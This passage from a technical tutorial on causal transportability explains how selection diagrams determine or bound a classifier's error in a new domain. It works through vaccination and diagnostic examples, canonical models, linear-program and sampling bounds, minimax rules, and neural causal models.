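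This result follows from the diagram without algebra. The only path from S to Y is S → Z ← Y, which is blocked because Z is a collider. If every path from S to Y is blocked given some set of features, the distribution of Y given those features is the same in both domains. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set S-admissible.

If the classifier also uses the test result, conditioning on Z opens the path. In the slides, each of Y and Z copies the variable before it with probability 80% and reverses it otherwise. A smoker with a positive test then has the disease with probability 94%. If the target clinic's test reports every result the other way round, that probability falls to 50%, although 80% of smokers are ill in both places. If the mechanism of Y were reversed as well, it would be 6%. (The slides give 5% for a reversal of Y alone, but with these equations that also gives 50%.)

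A confounder can have the same effect even when the domains share the label's mechanism. In the running example, S has no arrow into Y, but the path S → W ↔ Y opens when a classifier conditions on W. This is why the error of h1, which relies on W, rose from 1% to 50%.

The familiar kinds of shift correspond to simple diagrams with one arrow between features and label, no confounder, and one arrow from S:

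| Kind of shift | Direction | S has an arrow into | Shared | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X → Y | X | P(y given x) | P*(x) |
| Concept shift, such as a new grading scale | X → Y | Y | P(x) | P*(y given x) |
| Label shift | Y → X | Y | P(x given y) | P*(y) |
| Acquisition shift, such as a new scanner | Y → X | X | P(y) | P*(x given y) |

In each case, data from one source domain leave one factor of the target's joint distribution unknown, so they don't generally fix the target risk. Under label shift, for example, the diagnostic test from the earlier sections could have any target error between 5% and 20%, depending on the proportion of patients who are ill.

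With a single source and no target data, only distributions that are the same in both domains can be transferred. S allows the domains to differ but doesn't require it, so the target might be identical to the source. A quantity's value in the source is therefore always a possible value in the target, and if the assumptions also allow another value, they don't determine which is correct. With several sources, more distributions can be transferred if the sources differ from the target in different ways.

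### An example with two sources

Suppose X records whether someone is vaccinated and Y whether they become infected after a member of their household falls ill. The classifier h(x) = not x predicts infection only for unvaccinated people. Source 1 is a region with the same virus strain as the target but a different vaccination campaign, and source 2 is a region with the same campaign as the target but a different strain. The diagram is X → Y, with Δ1 = {X} and Δ2 = {Y}, and for now there is no confounder.

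In source 1, the joint distribution P1(x, y) is P1(0,0) = 0.0475, P1(0,1) = 0.1825, P1(1,0) = 0.7225 and P1(1,1) = 0.0475. In source 2, 14% of people are vaccinated. The figures come from a model by Jalaldoust and colleagues that has a confounder, but we cannot tell from two tables of X and Y whether there is one.

The classifier is wrong when Y = X, so

R*(h) = Σ_x P*(x) P*(Y = x | x) = Σ_x P2(x) P1(Y = x | x).

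S2 has no arrow into X, so source 2 supplies P*(x). S1 has no open path to Y given X, so source 1 supplies P*(y | x). In source 1, the classifier is wrong about 0.0475/0.23 = 20.7% of unvaccinated people and 0.0475/0.77 = 6.2% of vaccinated people. Weighting these error rates by P*(x) gives a target risk of 0.86 × 20.7% + 0.14 × 6.2%, or about 18.6%.

| | Vaccinated | Infected, if vaccinated | Infected, if unvaccinated | Error of h |
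|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 77% | 6.2% | 79.3% | 9.5% |
| Source 2 | 14% | 35.5% | 99.4% | 5.5% |
| Target | 14% | 6.2% | 79.3% | 18.6% |

The target error is about twice the error in source 1 and more than three times the error in source 2. The source errors average 7.5%, and neither one alone suggests that the target error would be so high. The classifier does badly on unvaccinated people in source 1, but there are few of them. Source 2 has many unvaccinated people, but its strain infects nearly all of them, so the classifier's prediction for them is almost always right. Like source 2, the target has many unvaccinated people, but it has the less predictable strain of source 1.

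More data now helps, because the assumptions allow only one value for the target risk. With 1,000 people from each source, the target risk estimate of 18.6% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the estimated error rate in source 1. The target estimate is less precise because it relies heavily on the 230 or so unvaccinated people in source 1.

### The general procedure

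For larger diagrams, we also take each part of the target distribution from a source domain that shares it. When there are confounders, a part may involve several variables.

Two variables belong to the same c-component (short for confounded component) if a chain of two-headed arrows connects them. A variable without a confounder forms a group by itself. In the running example, Y and W are one group because of the arrow Y ↔ W, while each cause C_j is its own group and so is Z. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per group:

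P*(c, y, w, z) = P*(c_1) … P*(c_10) · P*(y, w | c) · P*(z | y, w).

In general, the factor for a group is the distribution its variables would have if we fixed all the other variables by intervention. We can still compute it from ordinary source data by listing the variables so that causes come before their effects, then multiplying the probabilities of each variable in the group given everything earlier in the list.

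The procedure for the risk has five steps:

1. Write the risk as R*(h) = Σ L(y, h(x)) P*(x, y), with a sum over all values of the label and of the features that h uses.
2. Drop every other variable unless it is a direct or indirect cause of the label or of one of those features.
3. Split the remaining variables into c-components and write P* as a product of their factors.
4. For each group, look for a source whose discrepancy set contains none of the group's variables, and use that source's factor.
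5. If every group has such a source, compute the risk from the product. If some group has none, stop.

A source has to share the mechanisms of the whole group with the target. If the mechanism of W changes, the source gives the wrong joint distribution of Y and W, even if the mechanism of Y is the same. We cannot take Y from one source and W from another, because their dependence comes from a hidden variable that neither source records. If the vaccination example had a confounder of X and Y, they would form one group, neither source would share both mechanisms, and the procedure would stop.

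Step 2 can make a big difference. For h2, which uses only the ten causes, we can drop W and Z. Y is then a group of its own, and we can get its factor P(y | c) from either source. For h1, which also uses W, we have to keep Y and W together, and we can't get their factor from either source.

Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example with ten variables in three groups. The procedure takes {C1, C2, W1, W2} from source 1 and {Y, W3} from source 2, but no source shares all the mechanisms of {Z1, Z2, W4, W5} with the target. The procedure stops there, having reduced the unknown part of the target distribution from ten variables to four.

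A developer who gets stuck on one group may be able to collect a small amount of target data for it. Pearl and Bareinboim work through a diagram in which this is enough. Suppose sex influences smoking, smoking influences a lung disease, and both the disease and sex influence a breathing test, which the classifier uses to predict the disease. A new town differs only in how many men and women smoke. Then

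P*(sex, smoking, disease, test) = P1(sex) · P*(smoking | sex) · P1(disease | smoking) · P1(test | disease, sex).

A survey of smoking among men and women in the new town is therefore enough to determine the classifier's error there, without any diagnoses or breathing tests. If smoking histories were expensive to collect, data on sex and disease could be used instead.

### What the completeness proofs cover

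For distributions, there are proofs that when the procedure stops without a formula, none exists. The rules that Pearl and Bareinboim gave in 2011 for transporting causal effects were incomplete, meaning they could miss a valid formula. A follow-up by Bareinboim and Pearl gave a necessary and sufficient condition for such a formula to exist. Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions*, gave the first complete procedure for purely observational quantities such as P*(y | x).

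Lee and colleagues cover the most general version, with several sources that may each supply observations, experiments or both. Their algorithm, gTR, takes any conditional distribution in the target, with or without an intervention, and either returns a formula for it or fails. The algorithm is sound, meaning that every formula it returns is correct. It is also complete, meaning that whenever it fails, two sets of models fit the selection diagram and produce the same source data but give different values for the target quantity. Finding a formula would then require further assumptions, such as a limit on the form of the mechanisms.

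The simplest case of the completeness proof resembles the two targets with the grey patches. If no source shares the mechanism of Y, then Y can follow one function in every source and either of two functions in the target, and the source data are the same in both cases. For larger groups, Lee and colleagues build the two models from coin flips and exclusive-or functions, so that their difference appears only under the conditions specified in the query.

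These proofs apply to distributions, but the risk of a single classifier can be fixed even when the distribution isn't. For example, the procedure fails for h2 because no source supplies P*(c), but h2 has the same error for every combination of causes, so its risk doesn't depend on P*(c). When the procedure fails, a developer should therefore still check whether the missing factor affects the risk.

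Completeness also concerns what the diagram implies for source data in general, so failure means that no formula gives the target risk for every set of source data. The two disagreeing models need not match the source distributions a developer has, and those distributions may still allow only one value for that risk.

### Summaries of the features

Classifiers often use a summary of the features, such as a risk score or the output of a neural network's inner layers. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call any function R = φ(X) a representation. A representation is transportable if the source data, the selection diagram and the formula for φ together determine P*(Y = 1 | R = r) for every value r.

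A representation can fail this test even under covariate shift. Suppose R is the number of risk factors a patient has, and the probability of illness is 10% for patients with only factor A and 80% for those with only factor B. Among target patients with a count of one, the probability of illness depends on the proportions with A and with B. Source data do not show these proportions, so if A and B are the only factors, the probability could be anything between 10% and 80%. The count passes the test only in special cases, such as when every factor raises the risk equally.

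A weighted sum of the same factors can be transportable. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim draw the weights at random from a normal distribution, so with probability one, no two combinations of factors give the same sum. The sum then determines every factor, and P(y | x) is the same across domains. The weights 1, 2 and 4 would also work for three binary factors, because each sum from 0 to 7 comes from exactly one combination.

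Their general test sorts the features by what R reveals about them. R determines a feature if R's value fixes the feature's value, and constrains a feature if R's value only rules out some of the feature's values. All other features are free, and one can ignore any information R gives about them. The test adds a new variable R̄ to the diagram, with arrows from the constrained features, to represent the remaining constraint. R is transportable if gTR finds a formula for the distribution of Y given the determined features and R̄.

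In one of their examples, X has four features and R consists of three numbers:

R1 = X1·X2·X3/X4, R2 = X1·X2/(X3·X4), R3 = X2·X3/(X1·X4).

Since R1/R3 = X1² and R1/R2 = X3², R determines X1 and X3. It constrains X2 and X4 through their ratio, because R2·R3 = (X2/X4)². The mechanism of X4 may differ between source 1 and the target, and that of X2 between source 2 and the target, so covariate shift doesn't hold. But the two sources together still supply

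P*(y, x2, x4 | x1, x3) = P1(y, x2 | x1, x3) · P2(x4 | y, x1, x2, x3).

The probability of Y = 1 is the sum for Y = 1 over the pairs (x2, x4) that have the observed ratio, divided by the total for both labels.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested this formula on randomly generated models. A predictor that regressed Y on R in the pooled source data did only slightly better than guessing in the target, and more data did not improve it. A predictor based on X1, the one feature that causes Y, did better. With larger samples, the predictor based on the formula did best of the three, so discarding the non-causal features had reduced accuracy. The formula-based predictor had the advantage of using the true selection diagram, which a developer would rarely have.

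There may be no single best set of features to keep. In another example from their slides, {X1, X2} and {X1, X3, X4} are both transportable, but all four features together are not. By combining m copies of this pattern, they construct a diagram with 4m + 1 variables and 2^m transportable sets, each of which stops being transportable if any other feature is added. A diagram with 41 variables therefore has 1,024 such sets to compare.

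A transportable representation also does not fix the overall risk by itself. For a classifier that uses only R,

R*(h) = Σ_r P*(r) Σ_y P*(y | r) L(y, h(r)).

The sources determine P*(y | r), so the developer knows how often h is wrong for each value of R and can choose the best prediction for that value. To average these error rates over target cases, the developer also needs P*(r), which has to come from a source that shares the relevant mechanisms or from unlabelled target data.

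### Where the diagram comes from

All of these results take the selection diagram as given. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim acknowledge that the true diagram may be hard to obtain, and they study what a developer can learn from several sources without it. Pearl and Bareinboim assume that the learner knows, at least qualitatively, where the domains may differ. They concede that this knowledge may be partial in practice, and see the main benefit of the analysis as showing what knowledge a task requires and how sensitive the conclusions are to what we don't know.

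In the vaccination example, a virologist could say whether two regions have the same strain, and a health authority could say whether both regions ran the same campaign. The assumption of no confounder is harder to defend. Cautious people may be more likely to get vaccinated and to keep away from a sick relative, which would make caution a common cause of X and Y.

Data alone usually cannot settle such questions. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where the distribution of language skills is different. Language skills may matter themselves, or they may only reflect age. The same problem arises for a classifier's error. Suppose source records show an error of 10.4% for patients who are fluent in the local language and 17.5% for the others, and that 70% are fluent. In the target city, 58% are. At least three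 explanations fit these figures:

| Why error and fluency are related | Why fluency differs | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency itself affects the error | Fewer people learned the language | 13.4% |
| Both depend on age | The target population is older | 17% |
| Both depend on age | People of the same ages learned the language less often | 12.5% |

In the rows with age, the classifier errs on 5% of patients under fifty and 20% of older patients. Half of the source patients are under fifty. Of these, 90% are fluent, compared with 50% of the older patients. If the target population is older, only 20% of it is under fifty. The records contain no ages, so records of more patients from the same source would not help the developer choose between the three rows, but knowing why fewer people in the target city are fluent would.

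### When a diagram lacks an arrow

Adding an unnecessary arrow to the causal graph can leave the developer unable to determine the target risk, but it cannot make an answer wrong. If the graph omits an arrow that belongs there, the answer can be wrong with no sign of the error, and the size of the error depends on which arrow is missing.

In the vaccination example, suppose the target's campaign differed from source 2's, so the diagram is missing an arrow from S2 into X. Source 1 still gives the correct error rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, so the target's true error is between those two rates, 6.2% and 20.7%. If half the target population is vaccinated, the error is 13.4% instead of the predicted 18.6%.

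An omitted arrow from S1 into Y is more serious. If the target has a strain of its own, neither source provides any information about P*(y | x), and the classifier's error in the target could be anything from 0% to 100%. For example, it would be 44% if the strain infected half of unvaccinated people and 6.2% of vaccinated ones. The developer would still calculate 18.6%, with a small standard error, and could not detect the mistake from the source data.

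Source data can sometimes show that an arrow is missing. Suppose the developer had also left out the arrow from S2 into Y and assumed that source 2 matches the target completely. The prediction from source 2 would be 5.5%. But P(y | x) would then have to be the same in the target and both sources, whereas 6.2% of vaccinated people become infected in source 1 and 35.5% in source 2. In general, if neither S1 nor S2 has an arrow into any variable of a group, that group's factor must be the same in both sources. A developer can test this, but even if the factor is the same in both sources, it may differ in the target.

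A developer who is unsure about an arrow can add it and run the procedure again. In the running example, adding an arrow into Z doesn't change the result for h2, because h2 doesn't use Z or any effect of Z. In the vaccination example, if there is an arrow from S1 into Y, the assumptions no longer fix the risk, so the 18.6% figure depends entirely on the two regions having the same strain.

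## How high can the target risk be when the assumptions leave it open?

The 18.6% risk in the vaccination example was exact because the two sources together supplied every part of the target distribution. If both sources lack some part of it, the target risk has a range of possible values. The worst-case risk is the highest target risk among all target domains compatible with the source data and the assumptions. A clinic that can tolerate an error of 15% doesn't need the exact figure if it knows that the worst case is 12%.

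Jalaldoust and colleagues call the search for such bounds partial transportability. They define a target quantity as partially transportable if the source distributions and the selection diagram yield an upper bound on it that holds in every compatible target. An error rate always meets this definition because it never exceeds 100%, so the useful question is how small the bound can be. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), which are about choosing actions rather than classifiers, use a stricter definition that requires an interval excluding part of the range from 0 to 1.

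### Worst cases by hand

Under covariate shift, the target risk is Σ_x P*(x) e1(x), where e1(x) is the source error on cases with features x. This is an average of known error rates with unknown weights, so it can lie anywhere between the smallest and the largest of them. A classifier that errs on 5% of patients under fifty and 20% of older ones has a worst-case risk of 20%, which it would reach in a clinic with only older patients. (Jalaldoust and colleagues assume that every combination of values has some probability in every domain, so strictly speaking a target can come as close as one likes to such an extreme but not reach it.)

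The largest error rate may belong to a rare kind of case. Suppose 1% of source patients have an unusual combination of features and the classifier is wrong about 90% of them. They add only 0.9 percentage points to the source error, but the worst-case risk is 90%, because a target clinic might see almost only such patients. With 2,000 source patients, that 90% would be estimated from about 20 people. If a classifier always picks the more probable of two labels, its error is at most 50% for every x, so its worst-case risk under covariate shift is also at most 50%.

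Under label shift, each class has an unknown weight. If a classifier is wrong about 2% of healthy people and 20% of ill people, its target error is between 2% and 20%, depending on how many people are ill. In a source where 10% are ill, its error is 3.8%. To reduce the worst-case error, a developer could lower the threshold for a positive result, which catches more ill people but raises more false alarms. If the two error rates met at 7%, the target risk would be 7% however common the disease was, but the source error would rise from 3.8% to 7%.

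Under concept shift or acquisition shift, the assumptions leave open how features relate to the label in the target domain, so the target risk of any classifier that predicts each label for some inputs can be anything from 0% to 100%.

### The running example again

In the running example with ten causes, the mechanisms of the causes and of W may change in any way, while those of Y and Z stay the same.

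The target risk of h2, which uses only the causes, is still exactly 20%.

The classifier h3, which outputs Z, is wrong one time in ten when W differs from Y and never otherwise, so

R*(h3) = 0.1 × P*(W ≠ Y),

which is at most 10%. To reach 10%, take a target in which all ten causes are 0 and W is always the opposite of the hidden variable U_YW. Y then equals U_YW, so W always differs from Y.

h1 uses W as a proxy for U_YW. In the same target, all its predictions are wrong, so its worst-case risk is 100%. If W always equalled U_YW, h1 would make no mistakes.

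| Classifier | Source 1 | Source 2 | Possible target errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (causes and W) | 1% | 2% | 0% to 100% |
| h2 (causes only) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| h3 (Z only) | 4.5% | 5% | 0% to 10% |

h3 has the lowest worst-case risk of the three classifiers, and h1 has the highest. A developer with no target data therefore has a reason to prefer h3, if the diagram is right about Z.

### Response functions

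These cases were easy because a short argument covered every compatible target. Other diagrams require a search through all compatible models, which seems impossible because there could be any number of unobserved variables with any distribution. Balke and Pearl found a way around this problem in the 1990s, when they were bounding the effect of a treatment in trials where some patients don't take their assigned treatment.

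Their idea is easiest to see in the vaccination example, where X records whether someone is vaccinated and Y whether they become infected. A person's genes, habits and household can only affect Y by settling what happens to that person with the vaccine and what happens without it. That leaves four response types:

- never infected
- always infected
- infected only if vaccinated
- infected only if unvaccinated

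People of the same type are interchangeable here, so a single variable R_Y can replace all the unobserved inputs of Y. Each of its four values selects one of the four functions from X to Y. X has no observed causes, so its variable R_X has only two values, vaccinated and unvaccinated. If X and Y have a confounder, R_X and R_Y may depend on each other, and eight probabilities, one for each pair of values, specify the whole model.

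A model of this form is called a canonical model. Balke and Pearl used it for one diagram, in which 16 combinations of response functions are enough. In *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021) extended the result to every causal diagram with discrete observed variables. They prove that any SCM with such a diagram has a canonical counterpart with the same diagram, the same distribution of observed data and the same effects of interventions. The counterpart also has the same counterfactual probabilities, which describe what would have happened to the same person under different circumstances. A search through the canonical models for a diagram therefore covers every possible SCM with that diagram, even if the true unobserved variables are continuous.

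### The highest risk as an optimisation problem

Jalaldoust and colleagues apply this to several domains at once. They give each source i a canonical model Ni and the target a canonical model N*, and then look for the models that make the target risk as high as possible:

maximise E[L(Y, h(X))] under N*, subject to

- Ni produces the source distribution Pi, for every source i
- R_V has the same distribution in any two domains that share the mechanism of V, for every variable V

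Their Theorem 1 states that the resulting maximum is a *tight* upper bound on the target risk, which means that no compatible target has a higher risk and no lower number would be a valid bound. The actual target may have a much lower risk, and the bound gives no probability that its risk will be near the maximum.

The maximum can't be too low, because any set of SCMs that fits the diagram and the source data has canonical counterparts that satisfy the constraints and have the same target risk. It also can't be too high, because canonical models are themselves SCMs.

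The second half has a gap because the theorem equates the distribution of each R_V separately, which is too weak if two confounded variables both share their mechanisms with the same source. Suppose that source 1 in the vaccination example matched the target in both X and Y. The two domains would be identical, so the target risk would be the source risk of 9.5%. But the constraints would still let R_X and R_Y have a different joint distribution in the target, and the maximum would be 50.75%, which is a valid bound but far from tight. Requiring the joint distribution to be the same in both domains lowers the maximum to 9.5%.

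### One confounder in the vaccination example

The problem does not arise in the example as Jalaldoust and colleagues set it up, because source 1 shares only the virus strain mechanism with the target, and source 2 shares only the vaccination campaign mechanism. X and Y now have a confounder. The target risk of h(x) = not x is a sum of some of the eight probabilities, and the constraints are linear equations in them, so finding the highest possible target risk is a linear program. Standard software can solve it exactly, and it is small enough to solve by hand.

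In source 1, 18.25% of people are unvaccinated and infected. All of them are of a type that becomes infected without the vaccine. The target has the same mechanism for Y, so at least 18.25% of its population is of such a type. According to source 2, only 14% of the target population is vaccinated, so at least 4.25% must be unvaccinated and infected. The classifier is right about them, so its target risk is at most 95.75%.

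The following model reaches that figure. The entries are percentages of the population of source 1 and of the target:

| Response type | Source 1, unvaccinated | Source 1, vaccinated | Target, unvaccinated | Target, vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never infected | 4.75 | 72.25 | 77 | 0 |
| Always infected | 18.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 14 |
| Infected only if vaccinated | 0 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0 |
| Infected only if unvaccinated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

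Each type is equally common in the two domains, as the shared mechanism requires, and the source 1 columns match the data from source 1. In the target, the classifier predicts infection for the 81.75% who are unvaccinated and stay healthy, and no infection for the 14% who are vaccinated and fall ill. Source 2 adds no constraint because it has a different strain, so any pattern of response types is possible there.

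In this model, the vaccine makes no difference for most people, but who gets it differs between source 1 and the target. The campaign in source 1 might have reached mainly cautious people who were unlikely to catch the virus anyway, while the target's might reach mainly nurses, who are exposed to it every day. Source 2 ran the same campaign as the target, but its infections don't show who would have caught the target's strain.

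The model must include a few people whom the vaccine harms. If Y did not depend on X at all, the 23% of the population infected in source 1 would all be of the "always infected" type. Only 14% of the target population is vaccinated, so another 9% would be unvaccinated and infected, and the risk would be 91%. The maximum is also 91% under the weaker assumption that the vaccine never causes an infection.

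At the other extreme, the target risk can be zero. Suppose 4.75% of people are never infected, 4.75% are always infected and the rest are infected only if unvaccinated. This model also fits source 1. If the target's campaign reaches everyone who is never infected and nobody who is always infected, the classifier makes no mistakes. Mixtures of the two extreme models also satisfy the constraints, so every risk from 0% to 95.75% is possible.

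Without the confounder, the assumptions determined the target risk exactly, at 18.6%. Allowing a single unobserved common cause therefore removes almost all information about it. With 1,000 people from each source, the standard error of the upper bound is about 1.6 percentage points, and larger samples would not lower the bound itself.

Some work avoids the problem by assuming that there are no confounders. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) does this in its main analysis. In an application like this one, nearly the whole result would depend on that assumption.

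### A classifier that the confounder barely affects

The range depends on the classifier as well as the diagram. Suppose everyone also takes a test Z after the exposure. Its result depends only on whether the person is infected, and its mechanism is the same in the target as in one of the sources. It is wrong about 2% of uninfected people and 20% of infected people. A classifier that reports the test result then has the target risk

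R*(h) = 2% × P*(Y = 0) + 20% × P*(Y = 1).

The confounder still leaves P*(Y = 1) almost undetermined, between 4.25% and 100%, but the target risk must now lie between 2.8% and 20%. The developer has reduced the worst-case risk from 95.75% to 20% by using an effect of the label instead of a cause.

Jalaldoust and colleagues work through a similar diagram and note that only the joint distribution of the label and its confounded cause remains to be searched. They also simulate an example about Alzheimer's disease with one source hospital. Blood pressure affects the disease and shares a confounder with it, and the mechanism that determines blood pressure may differ in the target hospital. Of three predictors, the two that used blood pressure were no better than chance in the worst case, while the one that used only a symptom of the disease did better.

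In general, one can use every factor that some source supplies, as in the procedure for an exact risk, and bound only the others. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* does this for the average outcome of an action, and bounds the missing factors with a formula that Robins and Manski published around 1990. In the vaccination example, their reasoning gives the 18.25% above, because the share of people who would be infected if nobody were vaccinated is at least the share who are unvaccinated and already infected. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* has an algorithm that also splits the quantity by group and returns formulas for its bounds. Such formulas take much less computation than an optimisation, but their bounds can be looser, because they may bound several probabilities separately when those probabilities cannot all reach their limits at once.

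### Why larger problems are hard

A variable with k binary causes has 2^k combinations of causes, and a response function has to give a value for each. If the variable is itself binary, there are 2^(2^k) such functions:

| Binary causes | Response functions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

The label in the running example has ten causes, so its canonical model is too large to write down, although its worst cases took only a few lines to derive. For a confounded group, the number of combinations is the product of the numbers of functions for each variable, such as 2 × 4 = 8 for vaccination and infection.

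The problem also stops being linear when unknown probabilities are multiplied together, which happens when several groups are free at once. In the running example, P*(W ≠ Y) depends on the unknown distribution of each of the ten causes and on the unknown factor for Y and W, so it is a sum of products of eleven unknowns. This can also happen within one group. Zhang and colleagues give a diagram with three binary variables and two separate confounders, each of which needs 32 states. Every probability in that model is a sum of products of one unknown from each confounder. The two confounders have to stay independent, and a linear program that ignored this would give a valid bound that may be too loose.

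Zhang and colleagues note that maximising such a polynomial can take exponential time in the worst case. With a linear program, the software can prove that no higher value exists, much as in the argument about the 4.25%. But a polynomial can have several peaks, and a solver that stops at a lower one returns a number below the maximum. That number is not an upper bound, so a clinic that relied on it would be too confident.

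### Sampling instead of solving

Jalaldoust and colleagues offer a sampling method for discrete problems in an appendix to their paper. It is a Gibbs sampler, which draws each unknown in turn at random, given the current values of the others. In the vaccination example, the unknowns for each domain form a table of eight probabilities, one for each pair of R_X and R_Y. Before it uses any data, the method treats all tables as equally likely. It then repeats these steps:

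1. Assign every person in the source data a pair of response values that fits their record, with chances given by the current table for that source.
2. Draw a new table for each source, based on how many people now have each pair.
3. Draw a table for the target without using data, then rescale it until its totals for R_X match those of source 2 and its totals for R_Y match those of source 1.
4. Compute the classifier's risk in this target.

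For larger models, the sampler also draws the functions. Jalaldoust and colleagues discard the first 2,000 rounds, keep 10,000 and take the upper end of the resulting distribution of risks as the worst-case risk. They state a theorem that this upper end is a valid bound for any sample size and converges to the true maximum as the source data grow.

The theorem is about the upper end of the full distribution, and the highest of 10,000 draws can be well below it. For example, the risk of the classifier h3 approaches 10% only if W almost always differs from Y, which requires each of the ten causes to be almost constant in the target. If the sampler draws the probability of each cause uniformly between 0 and 1, and Y follows its true equation, fewer than one draw in 100,000 has a risk of 6% or more, and fewer than one in ten trillion has a risk of 9% or more. The paper reports worst cases of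 5% for h3 and 90% for h1, where the true values are 10% and 100%. The reported figures come from a search with neural networks, but Jalaldoust and colleagues say that the sampler's upper bounds match them.

For h(x) = not x in the vaccination example, they report 18%, but the exact maximum is 95.75%. Targets with a higher risk than 18% are easy to find, so bad luck in the draws can't explain the gap. For instance, if we divide each of the four groups in source 1 equally between the two response types that fit it, and let R_X and R_Y be independent in the target, the risk is 39.5%, and nothing about this model is extreme. The reported figure is close to the 18.6% risk without a confounder, so perhaps the search did not properly vary the dependence between R_X and R_Y.

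Using the exact upper end of the distribution would not solve the problem, because a finite sample never rules out any table completely. In this example, the upper end is 100% however much data there are. A slightly lower cutoff, such as the 99.9% quantile, does depend on the data, but with enough data it settles below the true maximum. With large source samples, a draw from the sampler with a risk of 60% is good evidence that the risk can be about that high, but the absence of higher draws is weak evidence that it can't be higher.

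### Choosing the safest classifier

A developer who can compute worst-case risks might look for the classifier with the lowest one. In the vaccination example with the confounder, predicting infection for everyone has a worst-case risk of 95.75%, the same as h(x) = not x. The other two deterministic rules, h(x) = x and never predicting infection, can both reach 100%. Tossing a coin has a lower worst-case risk than all four, because its risk is 50% in every target. No rule can guarantee a lower risk than that, because in one compatible target half of the vaccinated and half of the unvaccinated become infected.

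van Ommen (2019), in *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting*, treats this choice as a zero-sum game. An imaginary adversary picks any target distribution that is compatible with the source, and the decision maker picks a rule that keeps the expected loss as low as possible against the worst such choice. His example is the diagnosis of lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes pain, aspirin affects pain, and hospitals differ in how they prescribe aspirin. Only the mechanism of aspirin is free.

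Neither pain nor aspirin, alone or together, has the same relation to cancer in every hospital here, so an invariant predictor would have to ignore both and give every patient the same probability of cancer. The game has a better solution. In van Ommen's artificial numbers, half of the patients have cancer. Pain is certain for patients who have cancer or take aspirin but not both, and it has a probability of 50% for everyone else. Patients without pain therefore have cancer if and only if they take aspirin, so the diagnosis is uncertain only for patients with pain.

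He solves the game for two losses that score a predicted probability. The Brier loss adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, and the logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true diagnosis. His method also works for the error rate if the rule may choose its prediction at random:

| Loss | Safest prediction for a patient with pain and no aspirin | Guaranteed expected loss | Expected loss if one ignores both features |
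|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 58.6% probability of cancer | 0.343 | 0.5 |
| Logarithmic | 61.8% probability of cancer | 0.481 | 0.693 |
| 0-1 | "Cancer" with probability two thirds | 0.333 | 0.5 |

Each of these rules has the same expected loss in every hospital, whatever its policy on aspirin. Among patients with cancer, the rule's average loss is the same with aspirin as without it, and the same holds among patients without cancer, so the adversary cannot raise the risk by changing who gets the drug. The target risk is therefore a single known number, even though the target distribution is unknown and neither feature has a stable relation to the disease.

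The safest prediction differs for each loss, so van Ommen advises choosing the loss carefully before using this approach. For the 0-1 loss, the 33.3% guarantee also depends on the random choice, because a rule that always gave the same answer to patients with the same features could not guarantee an error below 50%.

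## Can the worst case be computed for images and other large problems?

An exact search over response functions suits problems with few variables. A label with ten binary causes has about 10^308 response functions, and even a 28-by-28-pixel colour image has 2,352 values, so the canonical model for an image is too large to write down. Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the list of functions with neural networks, whose size the developer can choose. They then search for the worst case by gradient ascent, which changes the networks' weights in small steps that raise the risk.

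### Neural causal models

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, 2021) introduced the neural causal model (NCM), an SCM whose mechanisms are neural networks. A separate network computes each observed variable from its direct causes in the diagram and random numbers between 0 and 1. If two variables have a confounder, their networks share one of these random numbers.

In the vaccination example with the confounder, a single random number u per person can replace the response types. The infection network could output "never infected" when u is below 0.77, "always infected" when u is between 0.77 and 0.9525, and "infected only if vaccinated" above that. The widths of these intervals are the shares of the three types in the worst target, where the classifier's error was 95.75%. The target's vaccination network then needs to output "vaccinated" only for people with u between 0.77 and 0.91. Source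 1 has the same infection network but a different vaccination network, which outputs "vaccinated" for other values of u.

Any SCM with discrete variables has an NCM counterpart with the same diagram and the same distributions, so a search over large enough networks covers every such SCM. But this does not make it easier to learn the true model from data. Xia shows that the causal hierarchy theorem, which describes the limits of what can be learned about causes from data, also holds for neural models. Two NCMs can fit the same source data perfectly and make different predictions about a new domain. The developer therefore still has to supply the diagram, which determines the input variables of each network.

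Using neural networks reduces the size of the problem. Jalaldoust and colleagues used seven-layer networks in their simulations. With 128 units per layer, such a network has roughly 100,000 weights, however many functions it could represent.

If two domains share the mechanism of a variable, their networks for that variable get the same weights. The random inputs have the same distribution in every domain by construction, so sharing the weights makes the whole mechanism the same. This also corrects a flaw in the theorem on canonical models, which allowed a risk of 50.75% in the vaccination example when source 1 matched the target completely. With NCMs, source 1 and the target have the same two networks and the same distribution for the random input those networks share, so the risk is the correct 9.5%.

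Jalaldoust and colleagues prove a counterpart for NCMs to their theorem on canonical models. They consider all NCMs that share weights as the selection diagram requires and fit the source data as well as possible. The highest target risk among these NCMs is a tight upper bound on the classifier's target risk in the limit of large samples. The theorem covers discrete variables and assumes that the networks are rich enough and that the optimiser finds the maximum.

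With continuous variables, neural bounds may not converge to the right values even as the sample grows. Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2024) construct such a case in *Partial Identification Using Neural Causal Models with Continuous Treatment*, which studies bounds on the effects of interventions within a single domain, with both continuous and categorical variables. They prove that the bounds do converge with Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how quickly a network's output can change with its input. A bound on target risk could also fail without such a limit. Suppose one feature is the dose of a drug, and no source patient took between 3.70 and 3.71 mg. A network could then give the label any value in that range without fitting the source data any worse, and the search for the worst case could put every target patient there.

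### The Neural-TR algorithm

Searching over every network at once would waste effort, because the sources often supply most of the target distribution. Neural-TR (the TR is for transportability) searches only over the rest:

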